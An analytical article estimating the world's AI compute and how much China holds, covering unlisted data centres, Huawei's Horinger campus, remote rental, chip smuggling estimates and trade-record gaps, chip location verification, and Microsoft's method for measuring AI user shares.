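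More than half of the world's AI compute is in places that Epoch AI has not listed, if its central estimate is right. The five largest listed sites average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If all 99 listed sites matched that average, their 15.7 gigawatts would support about 17 million H100e, and the world total would be about 37 million. Roughly 20 million H100e would then be at unlisted locations, compared with 12.5 million in November 2025. The unlisted compute has therefore probably grown, even though the share covered has roughly tripled. But the estimate's interval is wide enough that the unlisted amount could be less than 5 million or as much as 40 million.

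Some of the chips missing from the count may be at small sites. Epoch AI prioritises large data centres and thinks that those below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Many may be in ordinary city buildings without the visible features of a large campus. It would take more than 180 sites of nearly 100 MW each to hold 20 million H100e. That is a lot, but the AI Index counts more than 5,000 data centres of all kinds in the United States alone.

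The database is limited to data centres that opened in 2024 or later, with some exceptions, so it can miss new chips in older buildings. It also covers the United States far better than other countries. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to reduce this imbalance, but many local governments don't put their permits online, and substations in countries such as China are often hidden inside buildings.

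Some of the remainder may be chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI tries to allow for chips awaiting installation, but a wrong guess about the delay would change the size of the remainder even if no data centre had been missed. If the delay at the end of 2025 was two quarters instead of one, the known sites' share of running compute was a third higher than it seemed.

The rest could be estimation error, in either the chip total or the site total. An overestimate of Nvidia's sales, for example, would add chips to the total that don't exist. Errors can also pass from one dataset to another. Epoch AI uses its ownership estimates to guess which chips are in a building, and it based its estimate of xAI's chips on xAI's buildings. Its staff say they use only the independent parts of the ownership data for the site estimates.

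### A Chinese site: Horinger

China is the most important gap in the list of sites. Epoch AI's overview names American and Malaysian data centres but no Chinese ones, and its most detailed work on China names three large AI sites. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, while the AI Index lists 449 Chinese data centres of every size. International lists may be missing many Chinese sites, or the two counts may define a data centre differently.

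Epoch AI's study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site without the owner's help. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. The buildings look almost identical, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment, for which the cooling model estimated 286 MW of IT power.

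Cottier and Bye then had to work out which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because they were moving while the satellite's camera was recording. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown such signs. A local government notice from September described the completion of the fourth as a step towards operation, and Epoch AI expects that building to open in December.

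The next adjustment was for empty racks, since racks in the surrounding district are reportedly about 76% full. This would reduce the four buildings' total from 286 to about 216 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the three running buildings at 170 MW. Their chips are almost certainly Huawei's own, and Cottier and Bye inferred the models from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each counted as about 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

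The study's headline finding is that Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million H100e, which would make the share about 5.5%. Either way, the gap exceeds the uncertainty, since even the top of Horinger's interval is less than a tenth of the latest Colossus 2 figure. By the same data, Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power, so comparing the two in megawatts would make the Chinese site look more than twice as strong as comparing them in H100e.

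The reasoning is less secure for China as a whole. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a country can have a lot of compute in many medium-sized buildings. They estimate that Horinger had taken about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, and they don't locate the other 89%. Horinger also isn't an independent check on Huawei's sales, because Cottier and Bye used the sales estimates to decide which chips to assign to it.

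### The limits of national totals

Even a complete list of sites would not settle how much compute each country has. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, with the American company Oracle. Chips that Oracle owns there are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. All three are correct, but countries would rank differently under each measure.

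Epoch AI's ownership data put Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that China had access to 2.8 million, about an eighth of the world total in Epoch AI's data. It adds up four sources:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
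|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Epoch AI's 5% left out remote use. It also left out smuggled chips at first, but Epoch's staff have since added an estimate of them. Huawei is the only Chinese chip maker Epoch counts, while ChinaTalk includes at least nine others, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, whose chips add up to about 200,000 H100e. These different definitions explain most of the gap between the two estimates, 1 million and 2.8 million, so they don't contradict each other.

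Remote use is the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources and among the least certain. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres over the internet, and for years US export controls covered shipping chips to China but not renting them abroad. The estimate combines ranges for known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, with a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The Johor cluster has the biggest effect on the result. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

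A second estimate, from ChinaTalk, was based on how much compute China's AI industry would need to train and serve its models. It also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The authors compared notes only after finishing, so the agreement is some evidence that the order of magnitude is right. It is weak evidence for the exact figure, because the demand estimate relies on even looser assumptions and the supply estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

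The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a more recent estimate. It put China's total access in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on coverage in the *South China Morning Post*. The institute expected the rented part to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

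Chips rented abroad may be less useful than chips at home. ChinaTalk argues that long communication delays make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. One of its readers replied that distance hardly hinders training and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad matter more. The reader has a point about distance, since the chips that work together in a training run can all be in one foreign data centre, with only instructions and results crossing the border.

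The US government was also short of data. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. By November, Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips overseas, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). In mid-November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips.

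ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the rule requires foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Sellers also need licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain the licences. The estimates of 1 million rented H100e and the forecast for 2027 all predate the rule. If Chinese firms lose access to these data centres, China's total could fall even if the chips stay where they are.

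Official Chinese figures don't resolve the uncertainty, because they use different units. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second, at the end of 2025. If these are 8-bit operations, they equal about 800,000 H100e, less than half of ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast, they equal about 1.6 million H100e, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

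The government's earlier target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, and Hanso reports that it referred to 32-bit operations. An H100 performs ordinary 32-bit operations about thirty times more slowly than 8-bit ones, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100e when converted at 32-bit speed, but only 150,000 if mistaken for an 8-bit figure. The target also covered the country's computing capacity in general, including machines that do no AI work, so even the correct conversion doesn't give a number of AI chips.

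The OECD counts public cloud regions, the locations from which cloud companies offer computing to any paying customer, so it doesn't need to convert chips. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a country's businesses can rent AI chips within its borders, where its own laws apply. But like a count of data centres, it doesn't measure capacity. It also includes regions where the host country owns none of the hardware, and excludes companies' private data centres, however large.

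## Estimating smuggled chips

Sales totals already include smuggled chips, because the manufacturer sold them to somebody, but trackers lack data on where the chips went. When someone smuggles a server from Malaysia to China, the world's stock of compute stays the same but China's share grows. A tracker that relies on the original buyer's address will miss the change, as Epoch AI's ownership data did until 30 April 2026.

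The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, but in April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20 too. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports. Since December 2025 the United States has also allowed sales of the stronger H200. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically enter China in breach of the controls, so they exclude chips that Chinese firms legally rent abroad.

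Selling restricted chips is not illegal within China. Smugglers have to hide their work abroad, but sellers in China need customers and often advertise. Researchers can therefore look for chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains, or for chips on sale in China. Almost every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a supply chain and then sold in China, so the two approaches should give similar totals.

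### Alleged diversions

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses both approaches to estimate smuggling up to the end of 2025. For the diversion estimate, it lists 12 cases from indictments and investigative reporting, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The smallest involved a student with six chips. Together the cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

Two cases account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of the company's chips (111,000 H100e). Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

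Getting from these cases to a total takes two adjustments, one for false or overstated allegations and one for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

smuggled compute ≈ alleged compute × accuracy of allegations ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median estimate of accuracy is 80%. The table applies the formula first to the full 282,000 H100e, then to a lower figure that discounts the two largest cases.

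| Detection rate | All cases at full size (H100e) | Largest cases discounted (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25%, but its median diversion estimate is about 530,000 H100e, far below 900,000, mainly because it discounts the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although it alleges that most of the others went there too, so Epoch AI's simulation uses values between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it uses zero to 50,000 chips. Using the middle of both ranges would reduce the case total to about 191,000 H100e, which gives the figures in the right-hand column. These are close to the results of the full simulation, which has a 90% interval of 180,000 to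 1.6 million.

The study's main text gives a 90% range of 10–80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10–60% with almost the same median. The conclusion also uses 80%, so the footnote is probably left over from an earlier draft. In the simple formula, the choice of range changes the low end of the smuggling estimate by a third but barely affects the middle.

Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI's researchers based their median partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They argue that smuggled chips are easier to detect than some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. But BIS, the agency that enforces the controls, is small, which suggests a lower rate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington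 think tank, reports that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement. On the other hand, the largest schemes involve most of the chips and are harder to hide, so investigators may have found a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers.

With 80% accuracy and a 25% detection rate, every chip on the list adds 3.2 chips to the total, so the Megaspeed dispute has a large effect on the estimate. The discounted estimate falls from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e if none of the 50,000 disputed chips went to China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Grunewald adds that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having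 Megaspeed's servers.

More recently, two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information, a technology news site, that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than Epoch AI's 12 cases combined, though some of the chips may be counted in both. Even if the allegation is true, it wouldn't justify adding 240,000 chips to the estimate, because dividing by the detection rate already accounts for cases that were not yet public.

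### Sellers in China

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. From reports like these, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer journalists counted them. Its range for each seller's yearly sales is 204 to 12,000 chips.

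For example, 75 sellers that each sold 1,500 chips a year would sell 112,500 in total. Some companies arrange their own imports instead of buying from sellers, so Epoch AI also divides the total by its estimate of the share that goes through sellers, which has a median of 82%. In this example, that raises the total to about 137,000 chips. For the months when the H20 was restricted, the simulation allows much higher volumes, because the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, and that one seller had handled almost $400 million worth.

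The result also depends on how much sellers' volumes rise and fall together. Epoch AI's simulation applies a common market effect to all sellers and also varies each one individually. Drawing each seller's volume independently would make the range unrealistically narrow, because high and low values would cancel out, while using a single average for all sellers would make it unrealistically wide. The median for this side is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

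Epoch AI's researchers combined the two sides by averaging the simulated values, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined lower limit is higher than that of either side because an average of two independent guesses varies less than the guesses do. If the researchers had taken each simulated value from one side or the other, the lower limit would have been between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper limit between 1.6 and 2.3 million. The combined interval is probably too narrow, because the errors on the two sides are not fully independent. Five small cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers in the *Financial Times* report may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000,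 although its interval leaves a 5% chance that it is below 290,000.

The median of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's compute and about a third of the compute inside China. China had roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own production, so smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of its total at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", which may be a fair description of its share of the world's compute but not of China's.

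### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates gave lower totals than Epoch AI's, but the ranges overlap. CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk used that figure and added its own estimate for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's versions of their results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
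| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's median for the two years combined is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's total in chips but 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because the two estimates assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equal to about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. ChinaTalk also counts every chip in the 2024 figure as a full H100e, although about a third of them are older, weaker A100s in CNAS's model. Correcting that would lower ChinaTalk's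 total by nearly 40,000 H100e.

The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI copied CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers by the volume per seller, along with most of its input ranges. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The people behind the two earlier estimates also gave Epoch AI feedback on its study. If the newspapers' sources exaggerated their sales, all three totals would be too high.

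ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to single cases. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro news came out. A model that properly allowed for undiscovered smuggling would already have accounted for the likelihood of some large case surfacing, so its median should have risen less.

CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave a stock figure, those for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, which fits the median estimate of 140,000 for the year. But sellers may advertise chips they don't have yet, and several may list the same stock. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

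### Trade records

Customs statistics are a more independent check, because they don't rely on journalists or sellers. Every legal shipment should appear twice, as an export from one country and an import into another. Juniewicz compared the two sets of records for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes.

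Such gaps can have innocent causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporting countries don't, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. These differences are far too small to explain a gap of more than six to one. Differences in how customs offices record countries can be much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. If Malaysia also records the next stop, a server made in Malaysia and legally sent to China through Hong Kong would appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.

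Juniewicz's comparison can also miss smuggling because of the same rule. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so it would not add to the Malaysian gap. The $3.2 billion could therefore overstate or understate smuggling through Malaysia.

Customs codes are another problem, because AI servers share a code with ordinary servers, which are unrestricted. Nanos and colleagues try to separate them by price. They find that shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which only AI servers cost. This is good evidence that many of the machines contain AI chips. But prices reached this level only in 2026, so it supports Juniewicz's reading of 2024 and 2025 less well. Some of the expensive servers of 2026 could also contain H200s sold under licence. At about $34,000 each, the average price Megaspeed paid for its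 chips, the 40,000 licensed H200s would be worth $1.4 billion. Nanos and colleagues estimate suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more, so licensed sales could explain only a small part of it.

They also say, based partly on private data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the Abilene data centre's ratio of computing capacity to power, that would be about 1.9 million H100e, which is above the top of Epoch AI's interval. The figure would be lower if the chips were older, and it probably includes most of 2026, which is after Epoch AI's estimate ends. Part of the argument is that manufacturers ship more chips than data centres outside China report having. That gap suggests smuggling, but most of the world's compute is at sites that trackers haven't identified, and many of those sites are probably legal.

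Other public records show much smaller quantities. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement documents and Southeast Asian trade data. Its report *Covert Compute* (2026) identifies 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes in about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. The shipments are worth about half a percent of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

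Researchers have also found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces may show which type of chip a developer used, but not how many, or whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

### Who could narrow the range

Nvidia probably has the most useful records. It knows what it sold, it inspects some customers' sites, and it requires its cloud partners to tell it something about their own customers. In the Megaspeed case, a list of serial numbers with the place and date of each inspection would show whether the 50,000 chips were ever missing. It wouldn't show where the chips went after the inspections, because an inspection only shows where a chip was on one day.

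Customs agencies have the records of individual shipments behind the published totals. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit for US chips to leave the country (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Comparing those permits with China's import records would be a much more precise test than comparing yearly totals for all servers. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again, and a deputy minister announced a review of shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

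Permits record only the shipments that people declare. In October 2026, Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). One seizure is little help in estimating the total, because nobody knows how many similar shipments got through. The records are also split between governments that don't always share them. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, and Malaysia said neither country had sent it a formal request.

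Resellers know what they sold, but have little reason to tell investigators and some reason to exaggerate to customers. CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, as the US financial regulator does. It also suggests that BIS require notification whenever a restricted chip changes owner or country. Investigators would then have a list of chips to look for, instead of having to reconstruct one from leaks and indictments.

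US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). They chose shipments they considered high-risk, so the results can't be used to estimate the share of all chips that goes missing. Inspectors could estimate that share from a random sample. If they sampled 1,000 exported servers and couldn't find 30, the missing share would be about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2–4%. Some missing servers would be broken or legally resold, but the range would still be far narrower than that of any existing estimate.

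### Chips that report their location

Ping-based location verification could also help to prove where chips are. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with a signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out China. A slow reply is ambiguous, because the network may be busy.

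*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the best available method is a ping-based system with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET expects the cost to be feasible but "non-trivial", and recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. One difficulty in estimating smuggling this way is that a chip that stops responding may be in China, but may also be broken, switched off or in storage. The number of unresponsive chips would therefore be closer to an upper limit on smuggling than a count of it.

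The controls also cover more than location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats checks on who uses a chip, and for what purpose, as separate tasks. A chip in Malaysia could pass every location check while a Chinese company rented it. Malaysia doesn't require data centres to name their users, although people in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The BIS rule of November 2026 should help, because it makes foreign data centres identify certain users.

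As of mid-November 2026, US law did not require chips to verify their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating over whether to include the act in the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. The version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism, which could be pings or periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. They also need not be random, so they might not produce a usable estimate of how many chips are missing.

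The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. If his account is accurate, the industry's stronger objections concern cost and customers' trust. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also questions whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology with these controls built in.

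China objects on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China's objection matters more for chips that Nvidia sells there legally, which buyers there could refuse, than for smuggled ones. The bill would do little to locate chips smuggled by the end of 2025, because its requirement applies to later exports and transfers.

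## Counting people who use AI

Published figures for the share of people who use AI differ by up to a factor of three. Microsoft put it at 17.8% of the world's working-age people in the first quarter of 2026. The OECD's analysis of web traffic to chatbots gives about 28% of the population in a group of countries. Stanford HAI's AI Index gives 53%.

The AI Index's 53% figure covers only Americans aged 18 to 64, not the world. It comes from the RPS, a repeated survey, and describes 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. The AI Index mentions the survey and the age range only in a footnote. Its US rate of 28.3% is Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025. The two figures describe the same country in the same year, but one is almost twice the other.

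Microsoft's figures for the two halves of 2025 average 15.7% for the world and 27.3% for the United States. About 12 of the 37 points between Microsoft's world rate and the survey's 53% therefore come from looking only at Americans. The remaining gap, between 27.3% and 53%, comes from how the two sources measure use. Microsoft includes people aged 15 to 17 and the survey doesn't, but even if none of them used AI, leaving them out would add less than two points to Microsoft's US rate.

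Phone use and AI features inside other software are likely causes of the rest of the gap between survey results and Microsoft's count. Microsoft barely observes phones, and it leaves out those AI features, which people may have in mind when they answer a survey. Some people may also exaggerate their use. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes. A stricter threshold can't explain the gap, because Microsoft counts anyone who has visited a chatbot even once.

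The OECD's 28% is close to Microsoft's 27.5% for the "Global North", its group of richer economies, in early 2026. But the OECD's figure is a share of the population, Microsoft's is a share of people aged 15 to 64, and the two may cover different countries, so their similarity is weak evidence that either is right.

### Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft's figures cover 147 economies. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, describes how the company's researchers calculate them. They start with telemetry from Windows computers and tablets, which records visits to 19 AI products. These include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, as well as Chinese products such as DeepSeek and Russian ones such as Alice.

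The researchers first drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, or about three minutes a day. Our World in Data explains that this threshold applies to all the activity Microsoft records. AIport, an AI newsletter that criticised the method, took it to mean 90 minutes on AI tools, which would exclude most casual users. The threshold probably raises the share of AI users, the opposite of what AIport feared, because people who hardly use their computers presumably visit few chatbots on them.

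The next step deals with people who refuse to share their data. If a country's opt-in rate is at or above the world average, the researchers use its observed share of AI users unchanged. Otherwise they blend it with the world average:

blended share = w × country's share + (1 − w) × world average

Here w is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. AIport objects that blending undercounts use, which is true only where use is above the world average, since blending overcounts it in countries below the average. Parts of Europe have very low opt-in rates, so some high-ranking European countries may have even higher rates of AI use than Microsoft reports.

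The researchers then multiply the result by a device factor to get the share of working-age people who use AI on a computer or tablet. To estimate mobile use, they multiply the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, taken from the analytics firm StatCounter. If the ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead. Finally, they add the desktop and mobile shares and subtract an estimate of the people who use both.

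The table gives a worked example for an invented country where 40% of observed users visit AI products, compared with a world average of 20%, and people share data half as often as average.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blended share | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% | 30% |
| Desktop use, with a device factor of 0.5 | 30% × 0.5 | 15% |
| Mobile use, with a mobile factor of 1.2 | 15% × 1.2 | 18% |
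| Overlap | 15% × 18% | 2.7% |
| AI User Share | 15% + 18% − 2.7% | 30.3% |

If people in this country shared data at the average rate or above, desktop use would be 20%, mobile use 24% and the overlap 4.8%, for a total of 39.2%. The low opt-in rate alone therefore lowers the estimate by almost nine points.

The overlap matters even more. Multiplying the two shares assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues concede that this is probably wrong and may make their estimates slightly too high. In the invented country, if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 18% instead of 30.3%. The true figure must be somewhere in between, but the overestimate seems likely to be more than slight.

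The researchers calculate the device factor by counting devices per working-age person and rescaling the result so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The factor therefore only approximates the share of people with a computer. If the lowest country had 2 devices per 100 people and the one at the 90th percentile had 82, a country with 42 would get 0.55. The lowest country would get 0.1, as if 10 people in every 100 had a device, which is five times the real number.

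The minimum of 0.1 is meant to prevent unrealistically low estimates in poor countries, but it could also affect one of the paper's main findings. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, Misra and colleagues find that an average of 23% of people online use AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. They conclude that the main obstacle in these countries is access, not lack of interest. If the device factor raises estimates too much for countries with few computers, the formula makes interest there look higher than it is.

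Regional averages cause a more obvious problem. Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate, and the others share one with their neighbours. Burundi gets the East African figure of 6.4%. In their full country table, Misra and colleagues divide this by Burundi's own rate of internet access, about 12%, which implies that 55% of Burundians online use AI, not far below the 61% in Singapore. They leave countries with shared estimates out of their comparison of the 15 economies, but anyone who downloads the full table could easily be misled.

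As an outside check, they compare their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and name Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as countries with exceptionally high interest. The search data fit their estimate that 33% of people online in Pakistan use AI, but not their estimate for Sri Lanka, which is 12%, well below average.

### The latest figures

Microsoft published its results for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September.

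| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Roughly 5.3 billion people in the world are of working age, so 18.8% is about a billion users. The share rose by one percentage point from the previous quarter, as RYT9 correctly reported, which makes it almost 6% larger. 凤凰网 incorrectly reported the increase as about 1%.

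Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) confirms RYT9's figure for the Emirates. The overlap assumption has a large effect on a share this high. If desktop and mobile use there were equal, each would have to be about 48% for the formula to give 73.3%. If the desktop and mobile users were also the same people, only about 48% of the working-age population would be using AI. The Emirates would probably still rank near the top, since the same correction would lower other countries' shares too, but its actual share is much less certain than a figure of 73.3% suggests.

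Rankings are a poor guide to change, as the American figures show. When the United States rose from 24th to 21st in early 2026, it overtook Poland, Germany and Denmark, all within 0.3 points of it in the new ranking. Misra and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and differences this small could easily be noise. The next quarter, the American share of users rose by 1.7 points, more than the world average did, but the country stayed in 21st place and the trade publication MediaPost headlined its report *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

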